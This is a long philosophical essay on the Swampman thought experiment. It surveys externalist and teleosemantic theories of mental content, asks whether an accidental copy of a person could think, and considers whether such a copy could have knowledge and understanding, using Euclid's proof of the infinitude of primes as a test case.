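The copy has the best claim to understand "toaster", because that word works like "house". A machine is a toaster mainly because of what it is for. We would be wrong to call it one if it turned out to be for killing mice, but not just because its materials were unfamiliar. The copy is as ready as Davidson was to explain what a toaster is for. It may be unable to explain bread fully, since bread comes from wheat and "wheat" may work like "water". But it could still describe a device that browns slices of food, and that is most of what anyone understands by "toaster".

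In *Swampman of La Mancha*, Brown (1993) makes a similar point about murder. The paper is partly a detective story, in which the copy has never seen a murder, real or staged, but tells a lie that it could not tell without the concept of murder. A sceptic will say that the copy only made the sounds of a liar. But Brown also asks whether all murders share any physical features that could explain why they affect observers in the same way. If they don't, the original's understanding of "murder" can't depend much on contact with murders either.

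What the copy means by "water" depends on the planet it is on. If the lakes there contain H2O, the copy will drink it and call it "water", and will mean what Davidson meant by the word. If they contain XYZ, the copy will mean XYZ, because it has no earlier use of the word that would tie it to H2O. The hardest case is a planet with no such liquid. *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth* discusses a planet whose inhabitants are our duplicates and seem to see rivers and lakes, although there are none. Philosophers have used this case to argue against externalism, because it is unclear what concept these people express by "water". A copy on a dry planet would raise the same question.

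Present surroundings help least with "Berkeley", because the city does not exist yet and nothing connects the copy with it. The copy would say "Berkeley" if someone could take it to the modern city, but that situation is about as remote as possible. If it counts, so should one in which the copy visits a replica of the city. Jackman compares the copy's use of the name with our ancestors' use of "Prometheus". They expressed thoughts with that name even though it referred to nobody.

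Jackman suspects that names are a problem for a copy on Earth too. Swampman is disposed to apply "Putnam" to Putnam, but it also falsely believes that its use of the name comes from him. When people discover that they got a name from someone other than the person they apply it to, they usually decide that they were wrong to apply it to that person. So Swampman's first few uses of "Putnam" may be mistakes.

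### Good and bad fits

On Earth, the copy's abilities match its surroundings well. Its eyes are suited to the way light travels through air, its lungs to the mixture of gases, and its speech to the language its neighbours use. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) argues that such a match lets the copy acquire mental content within moments of appearing, though not at the first moment.

In Lalor's example, a fly is annoying the original, who is about to wave it away when the copy appears in a nearby swamp. The copy's hand starts to move in the same way, but soon stops if there is no fly nearby. If there is one, the copy's eyes follow it and guide its hand. Lalor thinks the states controlling the hand are now about the fly, because their success leads the brain to keep using them. Someone who rides a bicycle perfectly at the first attempt is really riding it, and he thinks the copy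 can similarly get its words right the first time. It may take slightly longer with words such as "beech", but the copy could ask a passer-by where the nearest beech tree is and pick up the reference from the reply.

This avoids the awkward result that the copy can never learn words it already uses perfectly. But feedback probably doesn't do what Lalor needs. In the first few seconds, the relevant parts of the copy's brain would stay as they were with or without a fly, as most brain tissue does, so success is hardly why they are still there. The fly clearly gives the copy something to be in contact with, and that may be enough for it to understand "this fly" without any reinforcement.

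Lalor's account has the advantage of covering cases where the copy fits its surroundings poorly. If the copy appears among people who speak another language, or on a habitable planet with no people, it loses much of the content that depends on a community but can still think about the physical things around it. In another case, the copy arrives in a city split evenly between two cultures that draw the boundaries between colours differently. The copy uses "red" as the first group does and "green" as the second does, and it is unsure where "blue" ends. Lalor thinks nothing determines whether it uses these words correctly until it belongs to one of the communities. He takes this to count against Fodor, since the copy's dispositions and physical surroundings are already in place. Fodor could reply that the copy's colour words are simply vague until then, as many people's are.

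Lalor expects the copy to have few thoughts or none if it fits its surroundings very badly, as it would where there is no oxygen and light travels too chaotically to show where anything is. He says the same of a copy moved to a new planet every instant, which sees a different species of fly-like insect each time and never finishes looking at any of them. Lalor himself would still be thinking about flies if this happened to him, because he has a home planet. Some will object that the copy's experience could be perfectly smooth and must mean something to it. He answers that we should not trust intuitions about a case so bizarre.

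He may be right about the insects, but his verdict is harder to accept for thoughts that do not depend on what is outside the copy. The copy's ability to work out that 91 is not prime doesn't depend on the light. It also always has its own body to think about. A copy that appeared where there was no oxygen would gasp and clutch at its throat. If it had a thought it would have expressed as "I can't breathe", it is hard to believe that the thought was about nothing.

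## Whether thought requires an evolutionary history

In Millikan's view, the organs of an accidental copy of a person have no function, because natural selection had nothing to do with their being there. The copy's lungs take in oxygen as well as the original's do, but they are not *for* taking in oxygen. When a person gasps in thin air, their lungs are failing to do what lungs are for, and Millikan denies that this could be true of the copy's lungs. She says the same of its brain, which is no more for thinking than it is for making good soup for cannibals.

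This bears on understanding because Millikan also holds that content depends on function. Her theory is a form of teleosemantics, and most teleosemanticists add that function depends on past selection. Millikan uses her theory to determine which parts of a person's past settle what a thought refers to, a question that her attack on wide dispositions left open.

### The frog and the fly

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring and the noise made no difference. On this account, a part's function is roughly whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to favour them. On some versions, only fairly recent selection counts, which explains why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, although they descend from wings.

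The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that something can have a function of this sort even when it is unable to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin, for example, still has the function of secreting it. By contrast, a mental state cannot have a functional role that it is unable to play, unless we follow Lewis and consider the role that the state plays in other members of a population.

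Teleosemanticists explain how a signal can be wrong in much the same way. Their usual example is a frog that snaps at flies:

1. One mechanism produces a signal. When something small and dark moves past the frog, its visual system sends a signal that depends on where the thing is.
2. Another mechanism uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue in that direction.
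3. The mechanism that uses the signal has a function. Earlier prey-catching systems spread because they got food into frogs, so that is what the present one is for.
4. The signal's content is the condition under which using it served that function in the past. Shooting out the tongue fed a frog only when there was food where the tongue went, so the signal means that there is food there.

Suppose an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, and the frog swallows it. The disjunction problem arises here too, because a signal that meant whatever caused it would mean *food or pellet*. A teleosemanticist can answer that pellets never fed a frog, so catching them doesn't help explain why frogs have prey-catching systems. On this view, the signal means *food*, and it is false when a pellet causes it.

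A signal also doesn't have to be reliable to have a meaning. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, as long as diving had saved enough beavers when the danger was real.

Teleosemanticists disagree about which mistakes the frog makes. Fodor objected that flies and small, dark, moving things occur together in a frog's natural surroundings, so selection could not have favoured snapping at one rather than the other. The usual answer is that selection favours a trait for only some of its effects, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood rather than for the sound they make. But this does not settle the frog's case, because the frog got fed *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, so both the feeding and the responding mattered. Millikan thinks the signal means frog food. The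 philosopher Karen Neander argued that a frog's eyes cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it, and the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. If she is right, the frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand has not seen the hand correctly.

Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, all colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red produces in them means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, even in a kimu that has never met a snorf and would run towards a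 red flag in the middle of a pack of them. On Neander's theory it means red, which is easier to believe. Both theories make meaning depend on past selection, so on either one an accidental copy's inner states would not mean anything.

People also have beliefs that none of their ancestors had. David Papineau, a British philosopher who developed his own version of teleosemantics at the same time as Millikan, starts with desires. A desire for food has the function of getting us food. If that desire and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is true if there is food in the fridge, because only then will going there satisfy the desire. This works less well for a desire that nobody has had before, such as wanting to dance round a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Papineau can say that such a desire gets its content from concepts that have already been useful in other desires.

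Millikan has a more general answer. Her favourite example, Schroeder reports in *Monsters Among Us*, is the chameleon. Selection favoured a mechanism that matches the animal's skin to whatever it is sitting on. When a chameleon sits on something no chameleon has sat on before, its new pattern still has a function, which it gets from the mechanism and the surroundings together. Evolved learning mechanisms could give new beliefs functions in the same way.

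### A copy without functions

The verdict on the accidental copy follows in four steps:

1. A state has content only if the mechanisms that produce or use it have functions.
2. A mechanism has a function only if selection favoured earlier mechanisms of its type, or if it gets one from something that selection favoured.
3. The mechanisms in an accidental copy have no predecessors, and nothing that selection favoured produced them.
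4. So nothing in the copy has a function, and none of its states has content.

Davidson thought that Swampman needed only time to acquire thoughts. On a strictly evolutionary theory, time would not help, because no amount of experience would give the copy ancestors. Nor could the copy understand arithmetic, which had seemed the most likely thing for it to understand without a past. Suppose the copy divides 91 by 7 and writes down 12. That is not the answer, but on this theory we cannot say that the copy was trying to find the answer and got it wrong.

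In "Swampman Meets Swampcow" (1996), Neander tried to make the verdict easier to accept by considering Swampcow, an accidental copy of a cow. Biologists assign animals to species by descent, so Swampcow is not a cow, and nobody thinks this refutes the biologists. Swampman is not a human being by the same definition, which Neander saw no reason for philosophers to change.

Millikan agrees with the biology but asks why it matters. William James once described a party of campers who argued about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. He had circled its tree, but the squirrel had kept moving so that its belly always faced him. Once we have described how each of them moved, there is nothing left to find out. Millikan argues that the dispute over Swampman's "thinking" is different, because scientists could not study him and us together.

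Her argument depends on what she calls real kinds, groups in which there is a reason why examining a few members teaches us about many. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one because frogs' genes are copies of earlier frogs' genes, and because selection keeps removing harmful changes. Samples of sulphur resemble each other because they share an inner structure. Davidson belongs to one kind with the rest of us, by descent, and to another with Swampman, by exact inner structure, but no kind contains both Swampman and the rest of us.

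Millikan accepts that we can infer facts about Swampman from facts about humans. Humans generally salivate at food, so Davidson probably does, and if Davidson does then so does Swampman. But she says this inference passes from humans to Swampman by logic alone, since nothing connects them except our stipulation that he matches Davidson. We also could not form a kind out of all possible swamp people. If chance can assemble anything, it can assemble a series of objects running from a swamp person to an elephant, or to the Eiffel Tower, each differing from the next by one molecule, so the kind would have no natural boundary.

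Millikan may be right that no science could generalise over humans and accidental copies as a group. But to conclude that Swampman has no beliefs, she also needs the claim that belief is a kind defined by common descent, as the human species is, and a functionalist will deny this. Consider Swampcow, an accidental copy of a cow. Few people would object to saying that Swampcow is not a cow, because being a cow depends on ancestry. Yet Swampcow could still give drinkable milk. Thinking may likewise be something a creature can do whatever its ancestry.

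The American philosopher Fred Dretske compared Swampman to a car. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes his example, in which a whirlwind assembles Twin-Tercel, a molecule-for-molecule match of Dretske's Toyota Tercel. The needle on Twin-Tercel's fuel gauge may rise and fall with the petrol in the tank, but it does not represent the amount of petrol, because nothing gave it that function. For the same reason, if the needle stuck, it would not be malfunctioning. Dretske hoped that people who agreed about the gauge would come to agree about Swampman.

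Most people will probably agree about the gauge. But an ordinary car's gauge gets its function from the people who design and read gauges, and without them, the needle couldn't mean anything to anyone. The states in the copy's brain already have a user, the copy itself, which will stay thirsty if they lead it to an empty tap.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* adds a theory of how the brain comes to represent things. It compares the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to a machine that takes a mould of a hat and makes a small plastic copy. The plastic hat represents the hat that went in. If the machine broke down and produced a blob that looked like Elvis, the blob would not represent Elvis. The cortex builds models of regularities in its surroundings. Swampman's cortex contains an excellent model of Davidson's house, but the model was not built from the house, so on this theory it does not represent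 the house.

The paper nevertheless allows Swampman what it calls pragmatic content. We can explain why he opened a door by what his inner model fits and what he applies it to. Davidson's past can also settle that one of his models is of elms, even if it fits beeches equally well and he has false beliefs about elms. Swampman has no such past, so nothing would settle which tree his model is of. This is a good reason to doubt that his "elm" means elm, but a weaker reason to doubt that his "house" means house, since his model of a house fits houses far better than anything else he will meet.

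### A discovery like "water is H2O"

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected that nobody cares about the history of a brain state. They imagine surgeons who repair damaged brains with silicon implants. Suppose loose molecules in the laboratory happen to form a perfect replica of an implant, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. A patient who recovered completely would have no reason to complain on learning where the implant came from.

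In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), Papineau adds a case that troubled him more, which he got from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen. If swamp people have no thoughts, it seems we could kill them for meat. They might still be conscious, but most people who eat beef believe that cows are conscious too. Killing people is different because people make plans and form relationships, which a creature without thoughts cannot do.

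Papineau distinguishes a role from whatever fills it. We think of water as a colourless, tasteless liquid that is good to drink, and chemists discovered that H2O fills that role. Beliefs also have an everyday role, and teleosemantics is a theory of what fills it in the actual world. Papineau thinks it is filled by states that selection shaped to keep track of particular conditions. Someone dying of thirst in an alien desert would be delighted to find a pool of XYZ, a different substance that fills the role of water, because we care about the role. That is no objection to the chemists' discovery. Likewise, teleosemantics can be true even though we would be right not to eat a swamp person, whose states fill the role of beliefs without having been shaped by selection.

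Papineau accepts that teleosemantics would be false if many swamp people actually existed. Similarly, chemists could make an exception for a few molecules of heavy water, but if much of what we drink had turned out to be XYZ, it would not have been true that water is H2O.

In 2001, Papineau did not say whether Swampman has beliefs. "Belief" may be a rigid designator, a word that refers to the same thing even when we talk about imaginary worlds. If it refers to states with a history of selection, Swampman has no beliefs. Or it may refer, in each imaginary world, to whatever plays the role of belief there, in which case Swampman has many. Papineau regarded this as a question about English that psychologists need not worry about.

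This protects the theory but does little to help us understand the copy. If the copy has states that fill the role of beliefs, and that role is what matters when we decide how to treat it, a functionalist can agree with everything Papineau says. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson similarly objected in reply that his view now differed little from functionalism.

Peter Schulte objected to the comparison with water, as Papineau (2022) explains in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*. Water is H2O, and it is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth. People had to discover both facts, but only the first identifies what water is, because only the first explains why water behaves as it does. Past selection does not explain a belief's present effects in this way. The belief that it is raining makes someone pick up an umbrella because of the present state of their brain, and Swampman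 will pick one up for the same reason.

Schulte thought that teleosemanticists could defend their view by building a standard of correctness into the everyday idea of belief. We think of true beliefs as correct and false ones as incorrect, at least in the weak sense in which some people think it incorrect to wear socks with sandals, and selection could explain where this standard comes from. Papineau replies that theories that don't appeal to history also distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so they can supply the same weak standard.

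A later paper in the journal *Synthese* challenges the claim that imaginary cases are irrelevant. If past selection is part of what makes something a belief, then nothing could be a belief without it. Even a merely possible Swampman with beliefs would therefore refute the theory, so its defenders have to argue that he has none. This seems right, since someone who says that a different substance, XYZ, could have been water is no longer claiming that being H2O is what makes something water.

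In his 2022 paper, Papineau addresses Swampman directly. He now says that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent", and he offers a new account of why history is part of the nature of representation. Members of a kind share many features that do not cause one another. The density of water does not cause its electrical conductivity, and a horse's mane does not cause its hooves. Something must explain why such features regularly occur together, and Papineau takes whatever does so to be the essence of the kind. For water, this is its molecular structure. Copies of *Moby Dick* are alike because they all derive from one original. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies evolved separately, but they all have acute senses, swoop well and have large beaks or mouths because selection shaped them to catch insects in flight.

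Papineau thinks that representation is a kind of the same sort as these flying insect-eaters. Animals with inner states that stand in for outside conditions usually have several other things in common:

- They have a range of such states for a range of conditions, as a frog has different signals for insects in different directions.
- They can recognise the same thing from varied evidence. A monkey can spot a leopard from the front or the side, in poor light or half hidden.
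- They work in stages, for example by detecting edges and distances first and solid shapes afterwards.
- Conditioning adjusts both what sets off a state and what the animal does about it.

Selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances explains the resemblance. Common ancestry does not, since sophisticated eyes alone have evolved dozens of times. Papineau concludes that this selection is the essence of representation. This lets him answer Schulte, who wanted the essence to explain what each state does. Papineau thinks it only has to explain why the features occur together across the whole kind.

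This is a better argument than the one from 2001, but it does not clearly exclude the copy. An accidental copy of a swallow could catch gnats over a pond, but on Papineau's account it would not be a flying insect-eater, because selection never shaped it. Selection explains why many animals share these features, but it does not follow that a bird must have such a history to be one of them. Papineau grants that history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today, and he is happy for others to study representation without assuming any history.

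### Mutants, hamsters and ferrets

Real cases may threaten teleosemantics, and Uwe Peters, in an article on Swampman in Grazer Philosophische Studien (2014), argues that they occur whenever a new type of representation first appears. Suppose that a chance mutation gives a primitive creature an inner state that responds to snakes and makes her avoid them. She lives longer as a result, and her many offspring inherit the state. On the teleosemantic view, the offspring's state represents snakes because it has a history of selection, though a short one. The mother's state has no such history, so on this view it represents nothing, even though she and her offspring avoid snakes in exactly the same way.

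Peters also mentions Graham Macdonald's argument that if the mother's state did not represent snakes, then representing snakes cannot have helped her survive, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured the state. A teleosemanticist can reply that selection favoured it because it led her away from snakes, which it could do before it had any content, just as the first hearts pumped blood before pumping was their function.

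Unlike Swampman, the mutant is not imaginary, but her case is much less troubling. It is much easier to believe that one new nerve response in a primitive creature did not yet mean anything than that something able to discuss the repair of a roof has no thoughts. As Peters points out, the case is more awkward for those who think, as Dretske did, that being conscious consists in representing things in a certain way. They have to say that the first creature with the state felt nothing while its offspring did, although they all behaved alike, and then it is unclear what the feeling contributed. Peters's reasoning also has the strange implication that, if one generation of selection is enough, Swampman's children could think even though he never did.

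Schroeder draws on experiments with infant hamsters (Métin and Frost 1989) and infant ferrets (Roe and colleagues 1990). In the hamsters, surgery made the nerves from the eyes connect to a relay in the brain that normally carries signals about touch; in the ferrets, the relay was one for hearing. The area of cortex beyond the relay then developed many of the properties of visual cortex. It had a fairly regular map of the visual field, with different cells responding to different orientations. The animals behaved as if they could see, though not well.

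That area evolved for touch or hearing. Schroeder argues that a teleosemanticist who relies on evolution must say that the ferret's new states represent sounds, if they represent anything, even though the ferret is plainly using them to see. He finds a similar problem in people. Around 90 per cent of people depend on the left half of the brain for language. If surgeons remove it in the first few years of life, the right half takes over, using areas that would otherwise have helped with visual memory, and the child usually recovers much of their language. Nobody would conclude that these people understand nothing they say because the areas they use for language evolved for something else.

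One reply, based on Millikan's chameleon, is that the rewired cortex may get its new function from an evolved mechanism that adapts the brain to whatever signals reach it. Schroeder answers that before modern medicine, individuals with such severe damage generally died without offspring, so selection never favoured flexibility on this scale. He compares the surgery to the work of Doctor Moreau, who in H. G. Wells's novel cuts and grafts animals until they walk upright, which does not make standing up a biological function of a leopard's body.

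But selection did not have to favour the mechanism for coping with surgery. A chameleon can match a tablecloth, though its ancestors were never selected for matching tablecloths. If cortex in ordinary ferrets organises itself to suit the signals it receives, it did its usual job in the rewired ones too. Neuroscientists would have to settle whether cortex develops this way, and the answer may be different for children who lose half their brain. Even so, the experiments suggest that what a piece of brain represents depends heavily on what happens to it during an individual's life, and an accidental copy has such a life even if it has no ancestors.

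### Shorter histories, and none

Millikan, Dretske and Papineau all accept that learning can create functions. If pressing a lever brings a rat food, the connections in its brain that led it to press grow stronger, and they persist because of what they did. This is like natural selection but much faster. Schroeder considers what would follow if learning were the only source of functions. Swampman would begin with no content and acquire it piecemeal. If he stumbled, the correction might give content to the states that direct his attention, but not to states in the parts of his brain that handle language. If little happened to him, he might have no mind for hours or days.

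Schroeder thinks this theory is also wrong about ordinary people. A child might happen to be born with the hearing part of her brain already arranged like a normal adult's. Learning would never have to select anything there, so the theory implies that she could not represent sounds, even though she would behave just like children who can. Swampman is in the same position with every word he already uses perfectly.

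Nicholas Shea avoids some of these problems in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In his account, an outcome is a function only if the system produces it robustly, from varied inputs and in varied conditions, and something has stabilised it. Evolution and learning can stabilise an outcome, but so can its contribution to the individual's own survival. An accidental copy produces outcomes robustly from the start. After several days, it is alive only because it has found water, and the states that guided it to the tap then have content, even if it never had to learn anything. This also avoids the objection to Lalor's fly example, since the copy's brain would not last without water.

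Michael Tye proposed that a creature without a design can still represent things if it functions well in the place where it has settled. Peters objects that its states could then gain content without any change in its behavior. Suppose the creature wastes energy running away from a harmless slithering animal. If those animals caught a disease that was deadly to it, running away would begin to benefit it, and the state that made it run would come to represent them. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Tye, thinks that consciousness depends on content, but less serious for an externalist about content alone, who already accepts that a thought can change when only the surroundings do.

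Bence Nanay's modal theory of function makes no reference to the past. It holds that a part has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness in possible situations close to the actual one. A heart that has stopped can still have the function of pumping, since pumping would keep its owner alive. Malfunction, and therefore error, is thus possible in an organism without ancestors. The copy's states can have content from the first moment, because reaching for a glass of water would already benefit it. Like Fodor, Nanay has to say which situations are close enough. The reference to fitness helps a little, since mechanical rabbits would provide no food, but it would not help decide whether the copy was thinking about its "wife" or her sister Elise.

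Success semantics, which Papineau traces to Frank Ramsey, also does without biological functions. It holds that a belief is true in the circumstances in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the thinker's desires, and that a desire is for whatever typically results from it and ends it. Schroeder suggests explaining representation by control instead of design. Someone who moves a salt cellar to show how a bicycle crashed makes it represent the bicycle while they move it, whatever it was made for. If some parts of the brain control others so that the controlled parts correspond to things outside the brain, those parts might represent things without needing a history. Schroeder admits that nobody has yet worked this out.

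| Source of the standard for success or error | When the copy begins to represent |
|---|---|
| Evolution alone | Never |
| Individual learning | Gradually, as feedback changes each part of its brain |
| Shea's stabilised functions | Once learning or survival has stabilised something it does, perhaps within days |
| Tye's well-functioning | After it has done well in its surroundings for long enough |
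| Nanay's modal functions | Immediately |
| Success semantics | Immediately, if what its desires would lead to counts as well as what they have led to |
| Schroeder's control | Immediately, if its brain contains the right kind of control |

One way to choose between these theories is to ask what we gain by saying that a frog represents food. According to Papineau, we can then predict when the frog will succeed as well as what it will do. It will snap whenever the signal occurs, but it will eat only when the signal is true. We could make the same predictions about an accidental copy of the frog. History also explains how frogs came to have this useful system. On a theory like Nanay's, we can accept that explanation and still treat evolution as a cause of representation rather than part of what representation is. The evolutionary requirement is therefore hard to justify, at least for simple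 thoughts about the things around the copy.

Papineau admits that it would at first seem odd to deny that an accidental copy of him could represent the wetness of the water it was standing in or the attractions of the dry bank. He is less sure that it could represent his wife Rose or Nelson's Column. Theories that explain representation without appealing to history do little to remove that doubt, because another woman might treat the copy just as kindly, and another column would be just as useful as a landmark.

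## Knowledge, skill and grasping why

Suppose that Davidson and Millikan are wrong, and an accidental copy's thoughts have content from its first moment. The copy may still lack some of what its original has achieved. Knowing a fact, grasping why it is so and being able to do something with it may each depend on the past in a different way. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is a useful test, because someone who has mastered it normally has all of these. Imagine an original who learned the proof at school and can still give it:

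1. Take any finite list of primes, such as 2, 3 and 5.
2. Multiply them together and add 1. Here that gives 31.
3. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it.
4. But at least one prime divides every whole number above 1.
5. So some prime is missing from the list. Since this works for any finite list, no finite list contains all the primes.

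The number in step 2 need not be prime. The primes from 2 to 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor was on the list.

The original can follow each step of the proof, see why it works and adapt it to new problems. She also knows it is Euclid's and remembers the lesson in which a teacher showed it to her. Her copy would say all of this about itself.

### True beliefs from lightning

The copy never had the lesson, so it is wrong to think it remembers one. Most of its beliefs about its own past are false in the same way. Ludwig notes that if he were a copy writing his paper, he would wrongly believe that someone had invited him to write it and that he had a deadline. The copy's beliefs about the rest of the past are about as accurate as the original's, so it is right that the proof is Euclid's, assuming it can think about Euclid at all. But this is luck, since the lightning could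 just as easily have produced a brain that credited the proof to Newton.

Most accounts of knowledge exclude luck of this kind. Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, recalls Roderick Chisholm's example of someone who sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog, so the belief is true. It is also reasonable, but it isn't knowledge. The copy's belief about Euclid is similar. The copy seems to remember a teacher mentioning him, and the apparent memory agrees with the facts, but the copy did not get the belief from a teacher or a book.

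It is harder to say what makes a mathematical belief lucky. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* reports Mark Heller's proposal that a true belief is lucky if it is false in at least one of the possible situations that matter in the context. On this definition, nobody could believe by luck that there are infinitely many primes, not even someone who decided by tossing a coin, because it is true in every possible situation. A better test is whether the believer could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. The coin-tosser could have, and so could the copy, if being assembled by lightning counts as a way of forming beliefs.

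Reliabilists think a belief is knowledge only if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Memory normally meets this condition, but only because it preserves beliefs that people first got from perception, reasoning or reliable informants. The copy's memory preserves beliefs that the lightning produced, so a reliabilist should say that the copy starts with no knowledge of Euclid or the primes.

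Evidentialists ask what evidence the believer has now. The copy has the same apparent memories as the original, so if these justify her belief that the proof is Euclid's, they justify the copy's too. The memories also give the copy equally good reason to believe in the lesson that never happened. But evidentialists can accept that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, as in the sheep case, so they can say that the copy reasonably believes the proof is Euclid's but does not know it.

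The theorem is different because the copy can check it without consulting anyone. It runs through the five steps and sees that each one follows. Its belief then rests on reasoning it has done itself, which seldom goes wrong in so short a proof. Reliabilists and evidentialists can both agree that it now knows there are infinitely many primes. It took step 4 for granted, but it can check that too, because a number that isn't prime splits into smaller factors and the splitting cannot go on for ever. The copy can know the theorem even if it is lucky to be able to reason at all. Someone who has just survived a car crash is lucky in the same way, and can still know what they work out in the ambulance.

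The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga's theory may not allow even this. *Proper Functionalism*, by Boyce and Plantinga, uses "warrant" for whatever distinguishes knowledge from mere true belief. It describes the view that a belief has warrant only if it comes from cognitive faculties that are functioning properly. If only a designer or natural selection can determine what counts as proper functioning, the copy knows nothing, not even that it is standing in a swamp.

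Critics see this as a serious objection. Defenders of the theory can say that the copy knows nothing, which seems obviously false, or that it does know things, which makes it unclear why knowledge should require a design. Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* draws on cognitive science to argue that the intuition behind the objection is mistaken. Graham's *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (2023) considers a different source of functions, the way an organism's parts help to keep it going. The copy's eyes and brain could soon have functions of that kind. Graham's approach seems better, because it is hard to see what a designer could add to the copy's grounds for believing a theorem it has just proved.

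### Understanding by luck

A person can know a fact, and even know what explains it, without grasping the explanation. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes taking a car with dead gauges to a mechanic, who blames the ignition switch. The driver has good reason to believe the switch is why the gauges are dead, but has no idea how a switch could do that. Similarly, a pupil can accept every line of a proof because a teacher vouches for it and still not see how the theorem depends on those lines. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Grimm suggests that the missing ability is saying what would happen if things were different.

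The copy has this ability. If someone asks what would happen if step 2 added 2 instead of 1, it will say the proof fails, because 2 would divide the result whenever 2 was on the list. For example, a list of 2 and 3 would give 8, which has no new prime factor. If someone asks about subtracting 1, the copy will say the proof still works unless 2 is the only number on the list. A pupil who had taken the proof on trust might not be able to answer either question.

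In *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, Morita (2024) discusses the philosopher Alison Hills's longer list of abilities. Someone who understands why a thing is so can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the result from the reason and the reason from the result, in this case and in similar ones. Morita argues that we judge whether people know something by how they came to believe it, but judge whether they understand by what they can do.

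By this standard, the copy understands Euclid's proof from the start. It hasn't yet followed any of the steps, because that takes time, but the original isn't following them either when she is thinking about something else. We say she understands the proof because she could go through it and answer questions about it, and the copy could do the same.

The American philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig used a story about luck to separate understanding from knowledge. A reader picks up an accurate history book that explains why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Most other books on the subject are full of errors, and the reader could easily have chosen one of those. Kvanvig thinks the reader doesn't know the facts in the book but does understand why the Comanches were dominant. The reader is lucky to have this understanding, but he thinks understanding requires only that the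 beliefs are true and that the reader sees how they fit together. On this view, the copy understands whatever history the original understood.

Duncan Pritchard, a British philosopher, accepts only part of this. He distinguishes intervening luck from environmental luck. In the sheep case, luck intervenes between the belief and the fact, because the person isn't looking at a sheep. Environmental luck affects a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The driver could easily have stopped at one of the fronts and believed it was a barn.

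Pritchard thinks that both kinds of luck rule out knowledge, but only intervening luck rules out understanding. Suppose Nero comes home to find his house on fire and asks a firefighter why. He can understand the answer even if most of the people nearby who look like firefighters are on their way to a costume party. But if he asks one of the partygoers, who happens to give the right explanation, he does not understand why his house is burning.

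The copy has never read a book, so its luck about the Comanches is of the intervening kind, unlike that of a reader who happened to find the one good book. The copy therefore understands Comanche history on Kvanvig's view but not on Pritchard's, although both allow that someone can understand in some cases where luck rules out knowledge.

Grimm thinks luck doesn't separate understanding from knowledge. For him, it matters how the good book's author found out about the Comanches. If the author did proper research, the reader may well understand, but we are also inclined to say that the reader knows. He cites John Hawthorne's example of six children who each look up the capital of Austria in a different book, only one of which is right. Hawthorne finds that people say the child with the correct book knows that Vienna is the capital. Grimm thinks they would be much less willing to say so if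 all the books had been written with a Ouija board. Likewise, he denies that anyone could come to understand the Comanches from an author who made everything up and happened to be right.

In a footnote, Grimm considers a "swampbook", an exact replica of a history book about the Comanches, made by lightning out of swamp matter. He says its readers would understand nothing about the actual Comanches. At most they would understand the logic of the story, or how things depended on one another in some possible tribe. The copied mind's beliefs about the Comanches also come from lightning, so Grimm should say the same about that mind.

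A reader who grasps the story still needs some connection with what actually happened, because the Comanches might have lived differently. Arithmetic requires no such connection, since the primes could not have been different. Anyone who sees how Euclid's theorem depends on steps 2 to 4 understands the actual primes. If a swampbook contained Euclid's proof, a reader who checked the steps would learn as much from it as from a school textbook. So even if understanding is a kind of knowledge, the copy can have it as soon as it has gone through the proof.

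The child's question about why the sky is blue falls between these two cases. The copy will answer that air scatters blue light more than red. This is a fact about the actual world, and at first the copy believes it only because of the lightning. But it can soon find some support by watching a sunset, since the same explanation implies that the sun should look redder when its light has passed through more air. Grimm could then allow that the copy was beginning to understand the colour of the sky, whereas it could not learn about the Comanches by thinking or looking at the sky.

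Belkoniene defends lucky understanding against another of Grimm's cases, in which Becky watches a blacksmith's hammer strike a chestnut on an anvil. The chestnut shatters, and she correctly concludes that the blow broke it. But the blacksmith normally heats the anvil until chestnuts explode by themselves, and times his hammer to touch them just then. This time he forgot to heat it. Grimm denies that Becky understands why the chestnut shattered, since she would have been wrong nearly every other time.

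Belkoniene replies that Becky does understand why this chestnut shattered, and lacks only the ability to tell which other cases are like it. Crystallographers were once in a similar position. They explained the sharp diffraction patterns of crystals by their atoms repeating at regular intervals. In 1984, Dan Shechtman and his colleagues reported such patterns from a material whose atoms do not repeat this way. This showed that the explanation applied to fewer materials than scientists had thought, but not that they had misunderstood ordinary crystals.

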